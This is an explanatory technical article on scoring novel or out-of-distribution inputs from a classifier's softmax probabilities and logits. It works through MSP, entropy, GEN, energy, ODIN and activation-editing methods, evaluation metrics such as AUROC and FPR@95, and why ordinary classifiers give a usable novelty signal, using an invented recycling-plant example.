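# Novelty scores from classifier softmax outputs: what they detect, and why detection does not tell an agent how to respond

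## What is a novelty score, and what does an agent need beyond it?

A novelty score is a number that indicates how much an input differs from the training data. One way to get one with little extra computation is to reuse the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories.

A recycling plant might sort waste using a camera over its belt and a classifier trained on pictures of glass, paper and metal. These three are the classifier's known classes (some papers call them normal classes). If a lithium battery comes down the belt, the classifier can only output one of the three, probably metal, and the sorting arm drops the battery among the cans.

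The answer comes out in two steps. The network first turns the picture into one raw number per known class; these numbers are the logits, and a larger logit counts in favour of its class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With K known classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

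Suppose the battery produces logits of 2.0 for metal, 1.0 for glass and 0.1 for paper. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, and dividing each by their sum gives 66% metal, 24% glass and 10% paper. A steel can with logits of 6, 1 and 0 comes out at 99% metal. The three probabilities must add up to one, so there is no probability left for "none of these". But the top probability is lower for the battery than for the can, and a novelty score can use this difference. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the score is the negative of the MSP, so that higher means more novel, the battery scores −0.66 and the can −0.99. The battery's logits were invented to show the score working, and softmax doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar object will get a low top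 probability.

### What counts as novel

A novel input, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from a different distribution than the training data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that even the field's founding papers had not defined "different". They proposed that a distribution is OOD, roughly, if the kinds of input it produces with significant probability have almost no probability under the training distribution. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier.

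Inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, like the battery. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, like a can under a failing lamp. Formal definitions vary slightly between papers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, which also changes the distribution of inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead holds the distribution of inputs fixed and lets only the link from input to label change. This separates the two shifts cleanly, but taken literally it does not fit the battery, since a new kind of object nearly always changes the distribution of inputs too. Tests often mix the two shifts. As Wang and colleagues point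 out, giving scenery from the Places collection to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, changes both the classes and the look of the images.

Most research is meant to detect only semantic shift, so an input counts as novel only if it belongs to no known class. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, and for game-playing programs built for one environment. In both cases, the model should refuse any input that departs from its training conditions.

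Some novel inputs lie closer to the known classes than others. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects (bottles, apples) as near-OOD. They treat digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD, which is easier to detect. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many and too varied to split by meaning, so they split its test sets by how well detectors actually did on each. This puts iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, in the far group. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) uses similarity of meaning and lists iNaturalist as near. Anyone comparing "near-OOD" results across papers needs to check which datasets each paper used.

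Being rare is also different from being novel. In *NovelCraft*, a dataset from a modified Minecraft game, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) define a novelty as something that suggests the agent's model needs revising, and an outlier as a rare event that the existing model already allows for. A flattened can painted green is an outlier because the metal class covers it, even though the sorter may see only one a year. A battery is a novelty because it calls for a change to the sorter. Both objects could score −0.66, in which case the score would not distinguish them.

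In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers use the names of these fields interchangeably. Yang and colleagues use "outlier detection" to mean picking the odd items out of a dataset that is already complete. They distinguish "novelty detection" from "anomaly detection" partly by attitude, since novelty detection treats the strange item as something to learn from, while anomaly detection looks for errors or fraud.

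### Alarms, and how to grade a detector

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the value above which the system raises an alarm. The table lists invented scores for 25 items on the belt, 20 from known classes and five novel.

| Novelty score (−MSP) | Known items | Novel items |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 8 | 0 |
| −0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.90 | 9 | 0 |
| −0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.70 | 2 | 0 |
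| −0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.40 | 0 | 2 |

Four items score above a threshold of −0.65: three of the five novel items, which are true alarms, and one of the twenty known items, which is a false alarm. The detector's recall, the share of novel items it catches, is therefore 60%, and its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 75%. A lower threshold would catch more of the novel items but would also stop the belt more often for ordinary cans.

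Researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random known one. The table holds 5 × 20 = 100 such pairs, and the novel item has the higher score in 84 of them, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

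AUROC does not depend on how rare novel items are. Suppose the plant handles 200 known items for every five novel ones, with scores spread as before. AUROC stays at 84%, but the threshold of −0.65 now yields ten false alarms for every three true ones, and precision drops from 75% to 23%. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which plots precision against recall over all thresholds. AUPR is about 72% for the 25 items in the table, while a random detector would get about 20%, the share of novel items.

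FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of novel inputs that pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. A lower value is better. At the threshold of −0.65 in the table, nineteen of the twenty known items and two of the five novel ones pass, so the FPR@95 is 40%.

"False positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers, because they differ on which class is positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count known inputs as positive, so a false positive is a novel input accepted as known. Yang and colleagues do the same, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count novel inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is the share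 of known inputs wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. In the table, that means catching all five novel items, which also flags 12 of the 20 known ones, so FPR95 is 60%.

Published false positive rates can look alike even when papers differ on which inputs count as positive. For the plain softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report 34.7% in one test, meaning that the detector missed about a third of the novel images. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9%, but their figure means that the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary images as novel. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, mixes the two conventions. It defines novel inputs as positive, then measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of known data is correctly classified. Under that definition, the rate would be 5% for every detector,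 because it would be the share of known inputs flagged as novel, so the measure makes sense only with known inputs as positive.

Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped and the score's sign is reversed, because every pairwise comparison is unchanged. But treating known items as the positive class raises the table's AUPR from 72% to about 96% on the same scores, mainly because known items are so common. Many papers therefore report both versions of AUPR.

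### Detection, characterisation and accommodation

Suppose the detector works and the battery sets off the alarm. This step, detection, establishes only whether the object belongs to a known class. Characterisation means working out what the novelty is and what it affects. In this case, the object is a battery, it can catch fire in the shredder, and the arm can lift it. Accommodation means changing the model, the plan or the behaviour so that the task succeeds despite the novelty, or with its help. The plant could add a separate bin for batteries and, once enough of them have turned up, a fourth class. A ceramic mug might get the same score as the battery but need only the reject chute.

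An agent that has only the alarm can still use a fallback, a response fixed in advance for any alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues mention flagging the input for a person or switching to a more conservative policy, and Yang and colleagues would have a self-driving car hand control to the driver. Stopping the belt for every battery and mug is safe enough, but no sorting gets done while it is stopped. Better responses depend on the kind of novelty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining as the options for a system that keeps learning, and notes that the right choice can vary even among shifts of the same type.

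The three-part division comes from research on agents in open worlds, where the objects, the rules or the other players can change after training. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) describe a cycle in which an agent detects unknown inputs, groups similar ones together and learns the groups as new classes. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) puts a "novelty characterizer" between the parts of the agent that detect and act, using a greeting robot as its example. The later version, *AI Autonomy* (2022), shows why the characterizer matters. The robot's job is to greet guests, so it should respond to a new face, but a new piece of furniture is just as novel and doesn't affect its job.

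Much of the vocabulary spread through SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the programme in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019). Work began that November and was planned to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA sought ways to measure and characterise novelty, systems that "act appropriately and effectively" when they meet it, and tests of those systems in several domains, including a military one. It asked for agents that could identify, characterise and act. Researchers in the programme came to write "detect, characterize, and accommodate", a phrase used in both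 *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023).

For SAIL-ON, DARPA defined novelty much more broadly than an unknown class, as any situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. Sevens suddenly becoming wild in poker would count. Doctor and colleagues list eight levels at which novelty can appear: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. An object classifier covers at best the lowest level, since a rule change may leave every image looking the same. DARPA similarly complained that classifiers that can reject unknown classes can handle letters appearing among digits, but not changes of task, context or goal.

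The programme also graded identification and response separately, both as a function of how many examples of the new situation the agent had met. The two grades can differ widely. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports a SAIL-ON evaluation in which agents played Monopoly in runs of 100 games, and the evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest of the run. On the hard version of one type of novelty, the paper's agent had a detection accuracy of 48%, against the best competitor's 24%, but it won only 29% of its games, while the best competitor won 43%. On the hard version of another type, its detection accuracy was only 32%, but it won 82% of its games, more than the 76% it won without novelty. That second result may be partly because the novelty made the game easier, since the best competing win rate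 was also slightly higher than without novelty (68% against 64%).

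## How is a classifier's output turned into a novelty score?

A novelty score can use either the softmax probabilities or the logits they are computed from. The two are not equivalent, because softmax discards some of the information in the logits. Three items on the recycling belt, again with invented logits, illustrate this loss.

| Item | Logits (metal, glass, paper) | Probabilities (metal, glass, paper) |
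|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 0 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% |
| B | 10, 6, 5 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

B's logits are A's with 5 added to each. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Any score computed from the probabilities alone is therefore the same for A and B. A score computed from the logits can separate them, but this helps detect novelty only if novel items tend to have lower logits overall.

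Most papers write their scores so that a high value means "known". The formulas that follow reverse the sign where necessary.

### Scores from the probabilities

With the MSP score, $-\max_i p_i$, A and B both get −0.976 and C gets −0.665, so C ranks as the most novel. Hendrycks and Gimpel justify MSP by observing that correctly classified inputs tend to have higher top probabilities than novel ones. They also warn against reading the top probability as the chance that the prediction is right. A novelty score doesn't depend on that reading, because it only has to rank novel inputs above known ones.

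MSP ignores how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes all of them into account:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. For three classes, the maximum is 1.099. A and B each have an entropy of 0.129, and C has 0.832. Entropy can separate inputs that have the same MSP. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% give 0.693, while 50%, 25% and 25% give 1.040.

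In practice the two scores perform about equally well. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. This equals $\log K - H$, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of MSP. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares entropy and MSP on six versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier and two sets of novel images. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists several variants of entropy, including collision entropy, $-\log \sum_i p_i^2$.

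Generalised entropy, or GEN, is a variant designed for novelty detection. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted a score for cases where the probabilities are the only thing available, since companies often keep both the network and its training data private. (Energy is out of reach in such cases, because nobody can recover the constant that softmax removed.) With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, GEN is

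$$G_\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\gamma}\,(1-p_i)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where $M$ is the number of top classes to include. The reasoning is that training pushes the classifier to put all the probability on one class, so known inputs should come out close to that, and even a small departure may be a sign of novelty. Each term is zero when the probability is 0 or 1 and rises steeply away from either end, more steeply for a smaller $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and all three classes included, A and B score 1.96 and C scores 2.48, out of a possible 2.58. If the top probability drops from 99.99% to 99.9%, with the remainder split evenly, GEN rises by about 11% of its range, and entropy by less than 1%.

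Stretching the scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. MSP, entropy and full GEN all give the same order when there are two known classes, but with three or more, GEN can give a different one because it gives small probabilities much more weight. For example, MSP and entropy both rank an input with class probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0% as more novel than one with 95%, 2.5% and 2.5%. GEN ranks the second input as more novel (2.12 against 1.57), because its leftover probability is spread over two classes instead of one.

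The same sensitivity causes trouble when there are many classes. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25 to the sum. Nine hundred such classes add 226, while the top class can add at most 0.87, so random variation in tiny probabilities could outweigh everything else. Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore sum over only the top $M$ classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the supplement to *GEN* (2023) uses $M = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. It shows how both settings affect detection on four novel datasets, then uses the same values on two more.

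### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. To score an input, each network computes its probabilities, and the score is then the MSP or entropy of their average. With $R$ networks, the average probability of class $i$ is

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_i^{(r)}$$

The training data should make the networks agree on known inputs but leave them free to differ elsewhere. Suppose one network gives an unfamiliar item the logits (5, 1, 0) and another gives it (1, 5, 0). The first gives metal a probability of 97.6%, and the second gives glass the same probability. The averaged probabilities are 49.7%, 49.7% and 0.7%, and their entropy is 0.728, compared with 0.129 for either network alone. The increase comes from the disagreement between the networks. If both made the same confident mistake, averaging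 would not raise the entropy.

An ensemble doesn't need examples of novel inputs, but a five-network ensemble takes about five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to run on each input.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest logit score is the negative of the largest logit, $-\max_i z_i$. It gives −5 for A, −10 for B and −2 for C. Unlike MSP, it doesn't make an input look more novel for resembling two known classes at once. With logits of (5, 5, 0), the top probability is only 49.8%, even though the evidence for metal is as strong as for A.

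Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits:

$$E = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The log-sum-exp, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, is a soft version of the maximum. It is at least the largest logit and at most $\log K$ above it. For A, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 152.1. The logarithm of this sum is 5.02, so the energy is −5.02. The name "energy" comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of lower energy.

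Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class connects the three scores:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \log \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} = z_{\max} + E$$

For A this is 5 − 5.02, or about −0.02, which is the logarithm of 0.976. For B it is 10 − 10.02, the same number. Adding 5 to every logit raised the largest logit by 5 and lowered the energy by 5, so the changes cancelled. Liu and colleagues object to MSP because known inputs tend to have both a larger maximum logit and a lower energy, and these differences offset each other when the two are added to give the logarithm of MSP. They illustrate this with two images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. An ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph had an MSP of 1.0, and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to no known class, had 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above,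 their maximum logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so the simpler logit score would have separated this pair just as well.

| Novelty score | A (5, 1, 0) | B (10, 6, 5) | C (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (negative) | −0.976 | −0.976 | −0.665 |
| Entropy | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.832 |
| GEN ($\gamma = 0.1$) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.48 |
| Maximum logit (negative) | −5 | −10 | −2 |
| Energy | −5.02 | −10.02 | −2.41 |

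All five scores rank C as the most novel, but their rankings would differ for some inputs. An item D with logits (12, 11, 10) has the same probabilities as C, so it would tie with C as the most novel item by MSP, entropy or GEN. By energy, D would be the most familiar of the four items, because its energy of −12.41 is the lowest.

Liu and colleagues expect known inputs to have low energy because of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for an input whose correct class is $y$. Reducing this loss pushes the correct logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and each of the others down in proportion to its class's probability. Suppose C really is metal, and one training step of size 1 acts directly on its logits. They move from (2, 1, 0) to about (2.33, 0.76, −0.09). Their sum stays the same, but the largest grows, and the energy falls from −2.41 to −2.59. A step like this always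 lowers the energy if the correct class already has more than half the probability.

The argument about training does not support Liu and colleagues' stronger claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy would mean an unlikely input. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when one constant is added to all of an input's logits. A classifier could therefore add a different constant for each input, making its energies arbitrary, without changing its loss. Real networks don't seem to do this, or energy would not have worked as well as it did in their tests.

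Energy has no settings to tune, but the *GEN* supplement found that on ImageNet it usually worked better with only the largest logits in the sum. The exception among the networks tested was ViT, a vision transformer. With only one logit in the sum, energy becomes the maximum-logit score.

### Temperature, and a small change to the input

Liang and colleagues took a different approach with ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), which keeps the MSP score but changes how the network arrives at it. Its first component is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

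$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. At $T = 10$, the MSP falls to 0.439 for A and B and to 0.367 for C. At $T = 1000$, the values are 0.3343 and 0.3337, barely above one third. The order of these three items is the same at every temperature. A and B always tie because the common constant still cancels after division by $T$.

For other inputs, changing the temperature does change the ranking. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog the logits (5, 4, 0), since dogs look a lot like cats, and gives a novel image (2, 0, 0). At $T = 1$ the MSP is 0.727 for the dog and 0.787 for the novel image, so the dog is wrongly ranked as more novel. At $T = 10$ the MSP is 0.398 for the dog and 0.379 for the novel image, so the ranking is correct.

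Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, an approximation that holds when $T$ is large:

$$\max_i p_i(T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}(z_{\max} - z_i) + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}(z_{\max} - z_i)^2}$$

The first sum measures how far the top logit stands above the others, and it tends to be larger for known images. The second sum adds up the squares of the same gaps and has the opposite effect on the score. It also tends to be larger for known images, even among images with similar first sums, because known classes often come in groups. An image of a dog, for example, has a high logit for cat and a low one for truck. Raising the temperature reduces the second sum's effect faster than the first's. In the example, the first sum is 6 for the dog and 4 for the novel image, so the dog gets the higher softmax score once $T$ is large enough. Liang and colleagues found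 little further change above a temperature of about 100, since by then the score depends almost entirely on the first sum. Salehi and colleagues describe this as taking the softmax score back to the space of the logits, though it recovers only the gaps between the logits and not their common level.

Temperature also matters outside ODIN, because a milder version of temperature scaling is a standard way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its probabilities match how often it is right. This rescaling can change the AUROC of MSP. In their supplement, Liu, Lochman and Zach report that for one ImageNet classifier it was 78.0% at a temperature of 0.2, 87.6% at 1 and 88.5% at 2, although their main text says that such rescaling should not affect the AUROC of MSP, maximum logit or energy. Of the three scores, only the maximum logit is unaffected, since dividing every logit by the same number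 does not change how inputs rank by their largest logit.

A high temperature makes the energy score less useful. The formula becomes $-T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, and as $T$ grows this approaches a constant minus the average logit, so the largest logit gradually stops counting more than the others. The gap in energy between A and C shrinks from 2.62 at $T = 1$ to 1.21 at $T = 10$, and approaches 1, the difference between their average logits, as $T$ increases further. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000, found that known and novel inputs became harder to tell apart, and recommended leaving $T$ at 1.

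ODIN's other component is a small change to the input itself. After computing the top probability at temperature $T$, the detector works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise that probability. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x; T)\big)$$

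Finally, ODIN runs the altered image through the network and uses the negative of the new top probability, still at temperature $T$, as the novelty score. This alteration reverses a well-known attack that changes an image slightly to lower the probability of its correct class. ODIN raises the probability of whichever class the classifier has already predicted, so it doesn't need to know the correct class.

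This helps because the classifier's confidence rises more for known images than for novel ones. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the top probability increases by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If that sum is 5 for a known image and 2 for a novel image with the same initial score, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 raises the logarithm by 0.005 for the known image and 0.002 for the novel one, so their scores now differ. Liang and colleagues measured the sum and found that it was usually larger for known images, including among images with equal softmax scores. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

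ODIN requires two forward passes and a backward pass for each image, and it has two settings to choose, the temperature and $\varepsilon$. For each novel dataset in their tests, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 novel images and used them to pick the best of ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. ODIN was therefore tuned on the same kind of novelty it was tested on. A recycling plant couldn't do this for objects nobody has thought of. They report that the choice of novel images for tuning made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for novel images by choosing $\varepsilon$ without them and replacing the fixed temperature with a function that the network learns, so the classifier has to be trained with that function in place.

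### Changing the activations first

Another group of methods keeps the score's formula but edits the activations that the network uses to compute the logits. There are often hundreds or thousands of these activations, each roughly indicating how strongly some feature is present. Each logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, so editing the activations changes all the logits. The detector then computes a score, usually energy, from the changed logits.

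ReAct caps the activations, on the premise that novel inputs often trigger a few abnormally high ones, which inflate the logits and make the input look familiar. It lowers any activation above a fixed cap to that cap, which is a percentile of the activations seen on the training data. With a cap of 2, activations of (0.5, 0.8, 12) become (0.5, 0.8, 2).

ASH keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest, which are most of them, to zero. One version does only this, one also replaces the remaining activations with their average, and one, ASH-S, multiplies them by a factor that depends on the input. SCALE uses the same factor but keeps all the activations. The factor is $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. For example, if the largest two of four activations are kept, (3, 3, 2, 2) gives an $r$ of 10/6 and a factor of 5.3, while (6, 2,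 1, 1) gives an $r$ of 10/8 and a factor of 3.5. Apart from the constants in the last layer, SCALE multiplies all of an input's logits by this factor, which amounts to giving each input its own temperature. Inputs with more evenly spread activations are scaled up more, so they tend to have lower energy. This helps if known inputs have more evenly spread activations than novel ones.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested the statistical condition behind SCALE's theory on the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark, and the condition failed in three. A more basic problem is that the factor makes sense only if activations can't be negative, which is true of many older image networks but not of most of the best recent ones. With activations of (6, 2, −3, −4), the total is 1, $r$ is 1/8 and the factor is only 1.1. If the total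 were negative, SCALE would shrink the activations it is supposed to amplify. ASH-S and SCALE did badly on networks with negative activations.

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), replaces each of an input's activations with the typical value for its rank. To build the reference list of typical values, they sort each known input's activations by size, then average the largest activations across inputs, the second largest, and so on. If the reference list is (5, 2, 1, 0), activations of (1, 9, 0, 3) become (1, 5, 0, 2). Every input ends up with the same set of values in a different arrangement. RAS has no percentile to tune. It needs a sample of known inputs, but these can be few, unlabelled and from outside the training set. It hardly changes the classifier's accuracy (76.0% instead of 76.2% for one ImageNet network).

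Guglielmo and Masana's results also cast doubt on the usual explanation that these edits work only by reducing abnormally high activations, because raising low activations helped too. They tried lowering only the activations above the reference and, separately, raising only those below it. Each improved average AUROC over plain energy on all four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from a narrower spread of energies within the known group and within the novel group. The average energies of the two groups did not generally move further apart.

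### What each method needs

| Method | Computation per input | Retraining | Extra data or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, maximum logit, energy | One pass | No | None |
| GEN | One pass | No | Two settings, $\gamma$ and $M$ |
| Deep ensemble | One pass per network | Several networks to train | None |
| ODIN | Two forward passes, one backward | No | $T$ and $\varepsilon$, tuned on novel images |
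| ReAct | One pass | No | Known data for the cap, and a percentile to tune |
| ASH, SCALE | One pass | No | A percentile to tune |
| RAS | One pass and a sort | No | A sample of known inputs |
| Energy with fine-tuning | One pass | Yes | A large set of outlier images |

The last row is an optional step from Liu and colleagues. It trains the classifier further, penalizing it when a known image's energy is too high or an outlier image's energy is too low. The outliers come from a large collection of miscellaneous web images, excluding any that appear in the CIFAR datasets.

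Methods that skip retraining can still depend on novel data. According to Guglielmo and Masana, people who use ReAct, ASH or SCALE typically use an outlier dataset to choose the percentile, and the best choice varies between networks. A published result for one of these methods may therefore reflect tuning on novel examples, whereas a result for MSP or energy comes from the formula alone.

Speed can also determine which score to use. Luxemburk and Čejka (2022), in *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option*, built a classifier that identifies which web service encrypted internet traffic belongs to, using data from a Czech research network with about half a million users. New services appear every week, so the classifier has to be able to label traffic as unknown. It also has to keep up with the traffic. Of the three detection methods they compared, they singled out energy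 for its balance between detection rate and speed.

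## How well do these scores detect novel inputs, and why do they work at all?

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the earliest evidence in their 2016 paper proposing MSP. They trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, mixed each classifier's test data with inputs from another source, and measured how well MSP separated the two. None of the classifiers had seen novel inputs in training.

| Known inputs | Novel inputs | Mean MSP of novel inputs | AUROC |
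|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes) | Random noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | notMNIST (characters from typefaces) | 92% | 85% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from five other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
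| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

MSP did better than guessing in every test, but only barely for weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to how closely weblogs resemble newswire. The classifier in that test was a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words in the weblogs belonged to classes it already knew, so this was a test of covariate shift. So was the test that gave product reviews to a classifier of film reviews (positive or negative), where MSP achieved 95%. The newsgroup test did introduce new classes, so its 75% is a better guide to what MSP can do when the new classes resemble the old ones.

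The digit classifier gave meaningless noise images a mean confidence of 91%, higher than its 86% average on the real digits it misread. But a detector only needs real digits to get higher confidence than noise, and they did in nine out of ten random pairs of a real digit and a noise image. Softmax makes both groups look nearly certain because it uses exponentials. With ten classes, a logit that leads the other nine by 5 gives a probability of 94.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96%. Both predictions look safe if these probabilities are read as confidence, but a threshold of 98% separates them.

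The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave noise a mean confidence of 77%, but the AUROC for detecting it was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because the 100-class task is harder (the classifier got 21% of its test images wrong, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10), so the classifier was less confident about its own images, which made them harder to distinguish from noise by confidence.

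### Why an ordinary classifier gives a usable signal

Training only rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart, so it isn't obvious why its output should carry any information about novelty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) points out that softmax scores detected unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 75% to 99% in published tests, even though many papers claimed that ordinary networks can't express uncertainty about such inputs. Methods designed to fix this supposed problem typically added only 1 to 5 points.

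Their explanation starts with the geometry of the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is usually small. If the activations and the weights for class $i$ are treated as arrows, $h$ and $w_i$, the logit of that class is approximately

$$z_i \approx \|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$$

where the bars denote length and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two arrows. Pearce and colleagues showed that the training loss is lowest when the weight arrows have equal lengths and point as far away from each other as possible (120° apart for three classes). Real networks came fairly close to this. Known inputs then lie far out along the arrow for their class, and there is plenty of room near the centre and between the classes where confidence is low. A novel input that lands there gets a high novelty score.

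To test whether this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues froze a small network's last-layer weights in different positions and trained the rest of the network to recognise three handwritten digits. They used pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. Evenly spread weights gave an AUROC of 98.9%, about the same as learned weights (98.6%). Three uneven arrangements gave only 70% to 74%, even though accuracy on the digits stayed above 99% in every case. Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in how well they detect novel inputs.

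Good geometry is not enough, because novel inputs also have to land in the low-confidence region. Pearce and colleagues argue that they tend to do so because a deep network acts as a filter. Its layers learn to pick out the features that distinguish the known classes and to discard everything else. A novel input rarely has those features at full strength or in the usual combination, so its activation arrow is shorter and less closely aligned with any class. They summarise the effect in a simplified formula, which assumes evenly spread weights and an input that is equally unlike all the classes except the predicted one:

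$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\|h\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\max}\right)}}$$

where $\cos\theta_{\max}$ is the cosine for the best-aligned class. One of the digits in their experiment had an activation length of 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64, for which the formula gives more than 99.99%. One of the clothing pictures had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. The formula gives 61%, and the network's actual confidence was 56%.

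They also tested the filter on random inputs. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, fed it more than 100 million random patterns, and collected the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits.

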